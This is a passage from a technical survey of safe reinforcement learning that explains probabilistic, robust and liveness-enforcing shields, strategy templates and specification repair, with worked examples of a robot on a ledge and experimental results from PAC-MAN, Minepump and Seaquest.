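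The guarantee assumes that measurement errors are independent and follow the stated distribution, and that the unknown quantities the agent is estimating do not change. An adversary is more likely than random noise to violate these assumptions. For example, it could leave the train's brakes alone while the shield measured them and became more permissive, then weaken the brakes.

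## Shields that permit a small risk

A shield that tolerates no risk keeps the robot off the ledge however rare gusts are. In some environments no such shield exists, because every action carries some danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets the agent take actions somewhat more dangerous than the safest one available. This shield needs the probability of each response from the environment, which a safety game ignores.

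### From observed habits to a risk for each action

Jansen and colleagues study a learning agent that shares a space with several agents it does not control. They call these other agents "adversaries", but each one moves randomly according to fixed probabilities, so they are not persistent adversaries. In the arcade game PAC-MAN, they are the ghosts that chase the player through a maze.

The designer first watches each opponent in small training mazes and counts its moves. The model assumes that an opponent responds to roughly where the player is, so the designer groups the player's possible positions into zones, such as "near and to the north". If $h(v,v',c)$ is the number of times the opponent moved from $v$ to $v'$ while the player was in zone $c$, the estimated probability of that move is

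$$B(v'\mid v,c)=\frac{h(v,v',c)}{\sum_{w}h(v,w,c)}.$$

Suppose a ghost stood at a junction 100 times while the player was near and to the north, and it went north 70 of those times. In the model, the ghost then goes north with probability 0.7 in that situation. Because the counts refer to zones, the designer can reuse them in a larger maze.

Adding these habits to the game turns it into an MDP. A state records each agent's position and whose turn it is. The model omits details that affect only the reward, such as which dots the player has eaten. This reduces a classic PAC-MAN maze from about $10^{50}$ states to about $10^{12}$.

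A model checker, a program that computes the probability of temporal logic properties in such a model, then gives each action a risk. The risk $r(s,a)$ is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows $a$ exactly when

$$\delta\cdot r(s,a)\;\le\;\min_{a'}r(s,a'),$$

where the designer chooses $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With $\delta=1$ only the safest actions remain, and with $\delta=0$ the shield blocks nothing. With $\delta=0.5$ the agent may take up to twice the lowest available risk. The safest action always passes, so the agent never runs out of permitted actions.

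Over an infinite run, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, and errors in the ghosts' estimated habits add up as predictions extend further ahead. Jansen and colleagues therefore compute the risk over only the next ten steps. They also treat each ghost separately and combine the results as if the risks of being caught by each were independent. Even with these shortcuts, the computation for the largest maze took about five and a half hours on a single processor core.

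### PAC-MAN and the warehouse

The player scored 10 for each dot and lost 1 for each step. At the end, it gained 500 if it had cleared the maze or lost 500 if it had been caught. The table gives averages over 300 episodes of training.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
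| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield improved the score in every maze, but it rarely led to a win against three or four ghosts. Several ghosts can encircle the player, and a ten-step lookahead does not detect the trap early enough.

In the second test, a fork-lift truck collected packages in a warehouse among other trucks. The crowded area around the exit was the most dangerous, so Jansen and colleagues shielded only the crossings nearest to it. With no shield, the truck finished 16 per cent of its runs successfully and scored −186 on average. Shielding two crossings raised these figures to 31 per cent and −27.6, and shielding eight raised them to 71 per cent and 420. Shielding more than eight made little difference.

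The opponents in both tests behaved consistently, which a persistent adversary would not do. A ghost that went north 70 times in 100 can go south exactly when that is fatal to the player. The separate risk calculations for each ghost are wrong if ghosts cooperate, since one can drive the player towards another. The shield in these experiments was also designed to weaken when the player stopped making progress, lowering $\delta$ until progress resumed. An opponent that can block the player's way could use this feature to make the shield permit more dangerous actions.

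This kind of shield, too, has to stay on after training. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) computed the same kind of shield at runtime, between the agent's decisions, and tested it on a two-player version of the game *Snake*. Shielded agents performed better during learning, but in most experiments their final policies behaved less safely without the shield than those of agents trained without one. This happened even when the learner received a penalty for every action the shield blocked.

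### Small risks add up

The rule with $\delta$ compares actions at a single moment. Jansen and colleagues point out that an action's risk is calculated as if the safest possible behaviour follows it, so a sequence of bad choices may still violate the specification with high probability.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a chain of three states. In each of the first two, the agent can move on safely or take an action that fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves on. In the last state, it fails with probability 0.1 whatever it does. The lowest available risk in the first state is therefore 0.1, and the risky action has a risk of $0.1+0.9\times0.1=0.19$. With $\delta=0.5$ the shield allows the risky action, because half of 0.19 is less than 0.1. Both risks are the same in the second state, so the shield allows the risky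 action there too. An agent that takes it both times fails with probability $1-0.9^3=0.271$.

Adding states to the front of the chain changes neither figure. After 20 risky choices the agent fails with probability $1-0.9^{21}$, about 0.89, and the shield will have allowed every one of them. A positive $\delta$ prevents this only if it is strict enough to forbid the risky action altogether. The shield evaluates each choice without accounting for the risks the agent has already taken.

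An absolute limit on each action's risk has the same weakness. If the robot is allowed a risk of up to 0.05 on each trip, it can cross the ledge every time and will probably fall within a hundred trips.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

The shields in the previous section made every policy safe and never interfered with one that was already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that shields can't always do both when the specification allows failure with some probability $\nu$. For every $\nu$ strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states in which no shield has both properties.

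Suppose $\nu=0.5$ and a fair coin sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one. There are four simple policies.

| In room 1 | In room 2 | Probability of failure | Safe for $\nu=0.5$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmless | 0 | yes |
| fatal | harmless | 0.5 | yes |
| harmless | fatal | 0.5 | yes |
| fatal | fatal | 1 | no |

Suppose the agent is in room 1 and proposes the fatal action. Blocking it would interfere with the second policy, which is safe, so a fully permissive shield must allow it. By the same reasoning, the shield must allow the fatal action in room 2, and then the fourth policy passes unchanged and fails with certainty. The shield observes only the room the agent entered, but whether the policy is safe depends on what it would have done in the other room.

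A designer therefore has to choose between allowing some unsafe policies and blocking some safe ones. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible everywhere the shield did not observe. It never blocks a safe policy, but it allows some unsafe ones. Their pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour everywhere it did not observe. It keeps the total risk below $\nu$, but in the experiments it was overly conservative. Some shields between these two are safe but could not allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the example, one such shield allows the fatal action only in room 1, and another only in room 2.

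Heck and colleagues approach such a shield step by step, starting with one that allows only the safest actions. When the agent proposes an action that the shield does not yet allow after the current history, they calculate the greatest total risk that any policy could run if it were allowed there. They add the permission only if that risk stays within $\nu$. The new permission takes effect in the next episode, because updating the shield during an episode can let an unsafe policy through.

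They tested the shields on a small corridor, two drone-delivery grids and a power-management problem. Each has a policy with no risk, so the lowest available risk is 0 and the rule of Jansen and colleagues blocked every risky action. A variant that permits a fixed amount of extra risk was usually either far too strict or far too permissive. In the power-management problem, an agent that ignored safety failed with probability 0.479. The variant left this unchanged, even though the permitted total was 0.01, while the step-by-step shield reduced it to 0.010. In the smaller drone grid, with a permitted total of 0.2, the step-by-step method allowed 66 per cent of the agent's choices when it could learn from recorded runs, whereas a shield that permitted no risk allowed 21 per cent. All these shields require the exact transition probabilities, so their guarantees no longer hold if an adversary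 changes those probabilities.

### A risk budget against the worst case

The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues removes that requirement and also tracks the total risk. It uses a robust MDP, where $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the set of distributions the adversary can choose from when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

The designer builds these uncertainty sets from samples of the environment. If the agent tried action $a$ in state $s$ a thousand times and landed in $s'$ ten times, the Clopper–Pearson interval gives a range that contains the true probability of that transition with a chosen confidence. The set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ contains every distribution over next states whose probabilities all fall within their ranges. The chance that at least one range in the model misses its true value is at most the sum of the individual chances, so a large model needs a higher confidence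 level for each transition.

The next step is to calculate how safe each state is in the worst case. As before, an automaton recognises the bad prefixes of the safety formula, and the calculation runs on the product. Let $\beta(s)$ stand for a bound on the probability of a violation from product state $s$. The worst-case Bellman operator updates this bound:

$$(\mathcal B\beta)(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the formula is already violated in } s,\\[2pt] \displaystyle\min_{a}\;\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,\beta(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

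The agent picks the action whose risk is lowest when the adversary makes each action as dangerous as its set permits. The shield can use any $\beta$ that this update does not increase, and repeating the update from a suitable starting point produces such a $\beta$.

The shield then gives the agent a risk budget, which starts at the permitted total $p$. At each step the agent chooses an action and also declares how much budget $v(s')$ it will have in each possible next state. This must be at least $\beta(s')$, so that the agent can always carry on safely enough. If the current budget is $y$, the shield accepts the choice only if

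$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,v(s')\;\le\;y.$$

The agent may also draw its action at random, provided the average of the left-hand side over the draw does not exceed $y$.

The soundness theorem guarantees that every policy that obeys the shield violates the formula with probability at most $p$, whatever the adversary picks from its sets, so $\inf_\tau \Pr^{\pi,\tau}[\varphi]\ge 1-p$. Even in the worst case, the expected budget never rises from one step to the next. Since the budget must be 1 once a violation has occurred, a violation probability above $p$ would push the expected budget above its starting value. When the sets come from data, the theorem holds in the real environment with the same confidence as the intervals.

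Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions on the model, for every safe policy there is one that obeys the shield and earns nearly the same reward. This is consistent with the two-room result because here the agent must commit before the coin lands. With a budget of 0.5, it can declare a budget of 1 for room 1 and 0 for room 2, and may then take the fatal action only in room 1. The shield therefore no longer relies on an assumption about what the policy would have done in the other room.

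Suppose that the robot has a risk budget of 0.05 for its working life and that the designer knows the chance of a gust at each step on the ledge to be exactly 0.01. After surviving one step, the robot has $(0.05-0.01)/0.99$, or about 0.040, left. After the whole crossing, it has 0.021. A second crossing would need 0.030, so the robot can no longer choose the ledge with certainty. It may still choose randomly between the two routes, as long as it picks the ledge with probability at most 0.70.

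### Shields learned from data

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their robust shields with shields that treat observed frequencies as the true probabilities. They tested both on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and PAC-MAN, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. The frequency-based shields often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently missed the required safety level. The robust shields met that level except in one PAC-MAN variant, where the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet it. Their rewards were lower when data were scarce, but with more samples approached those of a shield built from the true model.

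These measurements are coarse because each evaluation used 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. One task required a probability of 0.99, which 15 episodes cannot distinguish from 0.95. The theorem is better evidence for the robust shield than the experiments are, but the experiments do establish that the error in a point estimate is large enough to matter in practice.

Sometimes the agent cannot collect new samples and has to learn from existing records. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build an interval model from these records and allow an action if its worst-case risk is below a limit. They ran each experiment 1,000 times. In a PAC-MAN maze, the average score of the worst 1 per cent of runs with the shield was better than the average of all runs without it, for every size of dataset. The guarantee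 applies to each action separately and does not account for past risk, so small risks can still add up.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the shield every thousand episodes during training. A cautious shield blocks actions for which there is little data, which prevents the agent from collecting the data that would show they are harmless. The method therefore lets the agent ignore the shield when it explores, which in the experiments meant one step in twenty. This gives up safety during training to get a better shield later. In one task, where a gravity well could drag the agent in, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2 per cent of episodes without a shield and in about 4 per cent with one.

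Another of their tasks tests how far ahead a shield must look. The agent chooses between two roads of 100 steps, one safe and the other more rewarding but dangerous. Shields with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1 per cent of episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps, no episodes were unsafe. The shields in PAC-MAN looked only ten steps ahead, so a patient opponent could set a trap beyond that range.

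### The ledge with a permitted risk of 0.05

Suppose now that the robot may accept a risk of 0.05 on each crossing, and the designer has to estimate the wind from samples. The test then needs an absolute limit on risk. The detour has no risk, so the rule with $\delta$ would close the ledge for every $\delta$ above 0, however gentle the wind.

If the designer saw 10 gusts in 1,000 samples and takes 0.01 as the true probability, crossing the ledge has a risk of $1-0.99^3$, about 0.030, and the shield permits it. The 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval for the same data has an upper limit of 0.0183, which gives a worst-case risk of $1-(1-0.0183)^3$, about 0.054. A shield that checks each route against this worst-case risk blocks the ledge, while the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues would still permit choosing it at random with probability up to 0.93. With 100 gusts in 10,000 samples,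 the upper limit falls to 0.01215 and the worst-case risk to about 0.036, so the shield that checks each route permits the ledge again.

These figures assume that the wind is the same on all three steps, which lets the designer pool the samples. They also depend on the statistical method. Galesloot and colleagues use a simpler interval based on Hoeffding's inequality, which is wider for rare events and keeps the ledge closed even after 10,000 samples.

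| What the shield assumes about the wind | Highest chance of a gust per step | Worst-case risk of a crossing | Ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate, 10 gusts in 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | open |
| Clopper–Pearson interval, 10 in 1,000 | 0.0183 | 0.054 | closed |
| Clopper–Pearson interval, 100 in 10,000 | 0.0122 | 0.036 | open |
| Hoeffding interval, 100 in 10,000 | 0.0236 | 0.069 | closed |
| Adversary sets the chance, at most 0.05 | 0.0500 | 0.143 | closed |
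| Adversary with a single gust | 1 | 1 | closed |

The intervals measure the designer's uncertainty about ordinary weather. They don't account for an opponent who was absent, or held back, while the designer collected the samples. Such an opponent tips the robot off the ledge the first time it crosses, whichever calculation allowed the crossing. More data makes the robot more vulnerable here. The shield built on 1,000 samples happened to protect it by closing the ledge, but the one built on 10,000 samples has narrower intervals and reopens the ledge.

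Events that never occurred in the samples raise a similar problem. If the robot has taken a certain step of the detour 1,000 times without falling, the Clopper–Pearson interval still allows a chance of up to 0.0037 that it will fall there. Over ten such steps, the chance of a fall could be nearly 4 per cent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this by assuming either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. The second assumption lets them rule out transitions that have not appeared after enough samples. It is reasonable for weather, but an adversary may never take a certain action during sampling and still take it later.

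The soundness theorem allows a designer who knows a bound on the adversary's power to write it directly into the uncertainty sets instead of deriving the sets from data. The theorem then covers a persistent adversary who respects that bound. The last two rows of the table use this approach. In both, the shield blocks the robot from the ledge, and the detour adds only seven steps.

### Risk against an opponent who chooses

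Instead of widening the probabilities, a designer can put the opponent into the model as a player. The result is a stochastic game, in which some moves belong to the agent, some to the opponent and some to chance. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, extend a shield-building program called Tempest to such games. The risk of an action becomes

$$r(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\;\min_{\pi}\max_{\tau}\;\Pr{}^{\pi,\tau}_{s'}[\text{reach an unsafe state}],$$

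where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\tau$ the opponent's. The shield allows the actions whose risk is within a fixed limit, or the least dangerous ones if no action meets it. For the ledge, the designer can leave the lift's breakdowns to chance and give the gusts to the opponent. A step onto the ledge then has a risk of 1, and no amount of calm weather in the records changes that.

Pranger and Könighofer tried this in an extended version of MiniGrid, a popular set of grid worlds for reinforcement learning. The agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a second figure. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 1 for being caught, and a small penalty for each step. The shield permitted no risk. Over five training runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of its pursuer. The unshielded agent failed to learn to avoid capture, and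 the number of captures kept rising until the end of training.

The opponent in this experiment followed a fixed patrol route, although the shield was calculated for one that could make the most harmful moves. The training results show that planning for the worst case did not stop the agent from learning its task, but they do not test the shield against an opponent that exploits the agent's weaknesses. Protection against such an opponent comes from the calculation, which covers only the moves in the model.

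The limit of 0 also matters because an agent that takes only actions with no risk, even against the worst opponent, can do so forever without accumulating risk. Pranger and Könighofer state that the shield enforces its threshold however the environment behaves, but for limits above 0 this is true only of each decision individually. In their second experiment, on slippery ground beside lava, shielded agents with limits of 0.01 and 0.001 still fell in a few times. An opponent who can keep presenting the agent with small permitted risks may eventually cause a violation, unless the shield also limits the total risk over the whole run.

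## Shields for tasks that must be done again and again

The shields described so far can stop the robot from falling, but they cannot make it deliver anything. If the learner proposes waiting at A at every step, a safety shield allows it every time. The endless job $\varphi_{\text{again}}$ also requires the robot to visit A and B infinitely often, which takes a different kind of shield to enforce.

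### Why there is no action to block

A safety shield blocks an action that would leave the agent unable to avoid a violation. Waiting never does this, because the robot can still deliver its parcel later. Only waiting forever violates the formula. A shield could block the thousandth wait, but it would then forbid some runs that satisfy the formula, such as one in which the robot sets off after 1,001 waits.

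Such a shield enforces a deadline. "Deliver within so many steps" is a safety formula because a missed deadline can be detected from a finite history. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) cites Schneider's early work on the class of safety policies that a runtime monitor can enforce. A deadline works well if the designer can choose a realistic one. If the wind can delay the robot for an unknown time, it may be impossible to guarantee any deadline, and the safety game then has no winning region.

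### Parity games and strategy templates

In *Follow the STARs*, Anand and colleagues use shields to make an already trained policy meet recurring goals that have no deadline. These shields, called STARs (strategy-template-based adaptive runtime shields), start from a parity game, in which the agent and its environment move a token around a graph forever. Each state in the graph has a whole-number colour, and the agent wins if the highest colour that appears infinitely often is even.

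A designer can turn any LTL formula into a parity game by building an automaton and taking a product. For $\varphi_{\text{again}}$, two colours are enough. The state "round complete" gets colour 2 and every other state gets colour 1. If the robot keeps delivering, 2 keeps appearing and the robot wins. If it falls or gets stuck, only 1 appears from some point on and it loses. For the pendulum formula $\mathbf{FG}\,\mathit{up}$, states where the pendulum is down get colour 1 and states where it is up get colour 0, so the agent wins only if the pendulum eventually stays up.

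Solving a parity game usually yields one winning strategy. A shield needs many, so that it can leave the learned policy as much freedom as possible. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, showed how to compute a strategy template, which describes infinitely many winning strategies through rules about individual actions:

- The agent must never take an unsafe action.
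- It may take a co-live action only finitely often.
- If it visits the starting states of a live group infinitely often, it must take some action from that group infinitely often.

In the worst case, computing a template takes no longer than computing a single strategy with the standard algorithm. For a recurring goal, the template algorithm finds the live groups by working outwards from the goal. On the detour from A to B, ignoring gusts for now, the step into B forms one live group, the step before it another, and so on back to A, for a total of ten. Stepping onto the ledge is unsafe. The template turns a requirement about an infinite run into a small obligation at each stop, and a shield can track these obligations with counters.

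### Steering a learned policy

The shield needs the graph of possible transitions, but not their probabilities, the rewards or the method that produced the policy. At each step the policy supplies a probability $\mu(a)$ for each action $a$. For each live group $H$ the shield keeps a counter $c_H$, which rises when the agent visits one of the group's starting states without taking an action from the group, and returns to zero when the agent takes one. For each co-live action, a counter $c_a$ records how often the agent has taken it. The shield then computes

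$$\mu''(a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe},\\ \mu(a)-\gamma\,c_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live},\\ \mu(a)+\gamma\,c_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to the live group } H,\\ \mu(a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

It sets negative values to 0 and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It then removes every action whose probability is at or below a threshold $\theta$ and rescales again.

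The enforcement parameter $\gamma$ sets how strongly the shield interferes. Suppose the policy waits at a stop with probability 0.8 and steps forward with probability 0.2, and that $\gamma$ and the threshold $\theta$ are both 0.1. After 20 waits, the probability of stepping forward rises to $(0.2+2)/(1+2)$, about 0.73. After 70 waits, the probability of waiting falls to $0.8/8=0.1$, so the threshold removes that action and the robot has to move on. With $\gamma=1$, this happens after 7 waits. An operator can change $\gamma$ during the run, for example to send a robot with a low battery to its charger sooner.

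A small $\gamma$ keeps the agent close to its learned policy. Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy's discounted reward can be made arbitrarily close to the original policy's, provided the agent can win from every state. They prove the same for average reward with a recurring goal if the agent can also reach every state from every other. However, they point out that in such an environment, a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability already reaches the goal infinitely often with probability 1. The shield then changes only how often the agent reaches the goal.

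Their main experiment measured that frequency in 383 random grids, 5 to 13 cells wide. In each grid, a robot moved for 100,000 steps with a policy trained to maximise average reward, and the shield had to keep bringing it back to a goal region. The baseline was a policy with extra random moves, which also reaches the goal eventually. For a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the goal much more often than the baseline, whose visits were always very infrequent. Raising $\gamma$ increased visits but reduced reward, and this trade-off was worse in the 189 grids where the goal was far from the rewards.

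Another test applied a shield to a simulated lunar lander whose policy landed it safely but not necessarily on the pad. The shield, built on a coarse grid of the lander's continuous states, steered it to the pad. The paper provides recordings of this test but no success rates. Neither test included an opponent. The closest rival shielding tools were not available for comparison.

### Promises that depend on the environment

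Adaptive GR(1) shielding puts the designer's expectations of the environment into the formula. GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", is a fragment of LTL whose formulas have the form "if the environment keeps its assumptions, the system keeps its guarantees":

$$\Big(\iota^e\wedge\mathbf{G}\rho^e\wedge\bigwedge_i\mathbf{GF}\,J_i^e\Big)\;\rightarrow\;\Big(\iota^s\wedge\mathbf{G}\rho^s\wedge\bigwedge_j\mathbf{GF}\,J_j^s\Big).$$

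The superscripts $e$ and $s$ stand for environment and system. On each side, $\iota$ describes the start, $\rho$ is a rule for every step, and each $J$ is a condition that must hold infinitely often. A recurring assumption such as $\mathbf{GF}\,J_i^e$ is called a fairness assumption. Computing a controller takes polynomial time for GR(1), compared with doubly exponential time for full LTL.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses the winning region of this game as a shield. The shield blocks actions that break a step rule or lead to a state from which the agent can no longer guarantee the recurring goals. The goals therefore stay achievable, but the shield leaves the learner to pursue them. STARs go further and eventually force the agent to act.

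The new part is the response to a failed assumption. When a checker detects a violation, the system pauses the agent and a logic-learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. A second program then checks whether any controller can still keep all the guarantees. If none can, it produces a strategy the environment could use to force a violation, and the learning program uses this strategy to weaken the guarantees as well. The system then computes a new shield and resumes.

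Minepump, a standard test problem, illustrates the loop. A controller must switch a pump on after high water and off after methane, which the pump could ignite. The original specification assumed the two never occur together. In the test environment they sometimes did, so the two rules required opposite actions. The repair dropped the assumption and weakened the first rule to "switch the pump on after high water without methane". The table gives results for learners trained for 200,000 steps, with ten training runs each, and for two fixed controllers. The rewards are negative because they count penalties.

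| Minepump controller | Success in training | Success in the changed environment | Reward in the changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | 1.00 | 0.00 | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1,018 |
| Learner without shield | 0.00 | 0.00 | −672 |
| Learner with a fixed shield for both rules | 1.00 | 0.00 | −747 |
| Learner with the adaptive shield | 1.00 | 1.00 | −765 |

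The adaptive shield overrode 19 per cent of the learner's actions in the changed environment, while the fixed shield overrode 40 per cent. Two methods that train a policy under a safety constraint, without a shield, succeeded throughout training but in only about 1 per cent of episodes afterwards.

In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the specification assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step under water. In the test environment, it fell by two per step once it reached 48 of its 64 units. A fixed shield built on the original assumption had a success rate of 1.00 in training and 0.00 in the test environment. The adaptive shield kept a success rate of 1.00 in both, but its average reward fell from 225 to 59. A shield built in advance for the faster oxygen loss also succeeded every time, with an average reward of 76. The two constraint-based methods also never ran out of oxygen, but their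 average reward was only about 20.

### Gusts on the detour

What either method can achieve on the detour depends on how the wind behaves. Take a robot that tries to step forward at every opportunity, and let $\mathit{calm}$ mean that no gust blows during the current step. A conditional specification for its job is

$$\mathbf{G}\neg\mathit{fallen}\wedge\big(\mathbf{GF}\,\mathit{calm}\rightarrow(\mathbf{GF}\,\mathit{atA}\wedge\mathbf{GF}\,\mathit{atB})\big).$$

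| Gusts on the detour | What the robot does | $\varphi_{\text{again}}$ | Conditional formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause again and again | Arrives every time, with no time limit | true | true |
| Cancel at most two steps in any three | Arrives within 30 steps every time | true | true |
| Never pause | Stays safe and stuck | false | true |

The robot needs ten successful steps and gets at least one in every three, so the limit is 30 steps. If the gusts never pause, the assumption is false and the conditional formula holds even if the robot never makes a delivery. The safety part is outside the conditional because otherwise the formula would also hold if the robot fell during endless gusts.

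Anand and colleagues offer STARs in two versions. In the "sure" version, an opponent controls everything the policy does not, and every possible run must satisfy the formula. Such an opponent can cancel every step on the detour, so the robot has no winning strategy and there is no template to compute. In the "almost-sure" version, the environment stays random and the formula must hold with probability 1. A template then exists because random gusts eventually pause, but the guarantee does not cover an adversary who controls the gusts.

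The designer can instead treat a gust on the detour as a fault that makes the forward step temporarily unavailable. In the 2023 paper on templates, Anand and colleagues prove that the agent can still win if a faulty action is available on infinitely many of its visits to any state it visits infinitely often. The agent also needs a permitted action in the meantime, such as waiting. Gusts that pause again and again while the robot stands at its stop meet this condition, so they can delay the robot but can't prevent the delivery. In tests on more than 200 games with randomly chosen faults, most templates remained usable even when 30 per cent of the agent's actions were faulty. Random faults are a milder test than an adversary, which needs to disable only one step of the detour permanently to stop the delivery.

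The proof assumes that the controller can see which actions are unavailable. If the robot can't feel the wind before it moves, even an adversary who cancels moves in at most two of any three time steps can defeat a STAR. Suppose the policy steps forward with probability 0.01 and $\theta$ is 0.05. The counter returns to zero whenever the robot tries to step forward, even if a gust cancels the move. Right after a failed attempt, the probability is back at 0.01, so the threshold removes the action and the robot has to wait for at least one time step. It therefore never tries more than twice in any three time steps, and an adversary who sees each attempt can cancel them all. Resetting the counter only when the robot has moved would fix this, because the shield would then force it to keep trying.

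*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) shows that an agent may need a randomised strategy to make progress when it and the adversary move at the same time. Such a strategy gives some probability to every action that could succeed against one of the adversary's moves. If a stop on the detour had two gates and the adversary could shut one of them at each step, a robot that chose at random would eventually get through with probability 1, while one with a predictable choice might never do so.

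A fairness assumption can also hold without helping the agent. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) describes a cleaning robot that has to visit every room infinitely often, provided that every door opens infinitely often. A hostile environment opens each door while the robot is far away and closes it as the robot approaches. The delivery robot avoids this problem only by staying at its stop and trying again. If it kept walking back to A to recharge, the adversary could allow calm only during those walks.

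### Remedy or retreat?

Repair does not help a robot caught in endless gusts. The assumption $\mathbf{GF}\,\mathit{calm}$ is a liveness formula, so the checker never detects a violation and never triggers a repair. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that the checker issue a warning after a long delay. They encountered this problem in Minepump when they added the goal that high water always clears eventually. No controller could guarantee that goal, because methane might stay forever and keep the pump off, so they had to assume that methane clears for two steps in a row infinitely often.

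A designer can make the failure detectable with a stricter assumption, such as "never three gusts in a row". A third gust in a row then triggers a repair. If the repair only removes the assumption, endless gusts become possible and no controller can guarantee deliveries. The delivery goals then have to be removed too, which leaves only the requirement that the robot not fall.

Repair can reasonably be called a remedy, because the original specification had become impossible to satisfy and keeping it would not have produced any deliveries. In Minepump, the original shield had no correct action once methane and high water coincided, and in *Seaquest* it let the submarine run out of oxygen. Repair kept the most important rule. It also tries smaller changes before larger ones and leaves a readable record, so an engineer can see which guarantees no longer hold.

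But the scores overstate the method's success. Success in Minepump meant obeying the repaired rules, and the goal of clearing high water did not count. Success in *Seaquest* covered only oxygen, since the shield cannot enforce the rescue of divers. In the repair record that Georgescu and colleagues print, the system deleted the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest of four levels, but a submarine that gives up those goals still scores 1.00.

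A persistent adversary makes the loss of guarantees worse, because each repair leaves the assumptions and guarantees either unchanged or weaker, and no later step restores them. Three gusts in a row could permanently cancel the delivery goals, even if the wind then dropped for good. An adversary who chooses which assumptions to break could eventually remove every guarantee that depends on them. Repair also starts only after a violation, which is too late if a gust has lifted the robot over the rails. Repair is a reasonable remedy for a pump or a submarine whose surroundings have changed once and by accident, but Georgescu and colleagues leave adversarial settings to future work.

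Krishna and colleagues propose a method that gives up fewer guarantees. It computes in advance the best strategy for every possible set of recurring assumptions that the environment might satisfy. During the run, monitors use the gaps between events to estimate which assumptions hold, and the system picks a strategy at random, weighted by those estimates. It gradually settles on the strategy that fulfils the most guarantees, and in their benchmarks it did so within a few hundred steps. Because the monitors keep updating, the system can resume an abandoned goal when the environment satisfies more of the assumptions.

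The proof requires two conditions. First, the set of assumptions that the environment keeps must not depend on the agent's strategy, as long as the agent doesn't obstruct them. Second, the gaps between recurring events must have a fixed upper limit. An adversary who watches the robot and then decides which assumptions to break violates the first condition. A wind that can cancel at most two of any three consecutive steps meets both conditions, but a designer who knows that limit can already promise each delivery within 30 steps.

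## Rewards derived from an automaton

Shields need at least a coarse model of the environment, and most leave the task to a hand-written reward. Another line of work avoids both by deriving the reward from the formula's automaton, so that an ordinary learner such as Q-learning can search for the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. The learner never estimates transition probabilities. It reads the labels and updates the automaton's state as it runs, so nobody has to build the product of the environment and the automaton in advance.

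### A reward that selects the wrong policy

Sadigh and colleagues proposed a reward of this kind in 2014. They used a deterministic Rabin automaton, in which the current state and label determine the next state. Its acceptance rule is a list of pairs of transition sets, $(B_1,G_1),\ldots,(B_k,G_k)$. A run satisfies the formula if, for at least one pair, it takes transitions from $B_i$ only finitely often and transitions from $G_i$ infinitely often. The pendulum formula $\mathbf{FG}\,\mathit{up}$ needs only one pair, in which $B$ contains the transitions with the pendulum down and $G$ contains those with the pendulum up.

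Each pair yields its own reward function, which Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$\rho_i(e)=\begin{cases}-R_- & \text{if } e\in B_i,\\ R_+ & \text{if } e\in G_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $e$ is a transition of the product and $R_-$ and $R_+$ are positive numbers. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then at least one of the pairs is enough to find such a policy. With a discount factor close enough to 1 and a large enough penalty, every policy that maximises that pair's reward would satisfy the formula with probability 1.

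Hahn and colleagues refuted this with a grid of four cells. The agent starts in one corner. The cell beside it has the label $g_0$, the cell below it has the label $g_1$, and the cell diagonally opposite has the label $b$, for bad. The agent can rest, which keeps it where it is, or go, which moves it sideways with probability $p$ and vertically with probability $1-p$. The formula is

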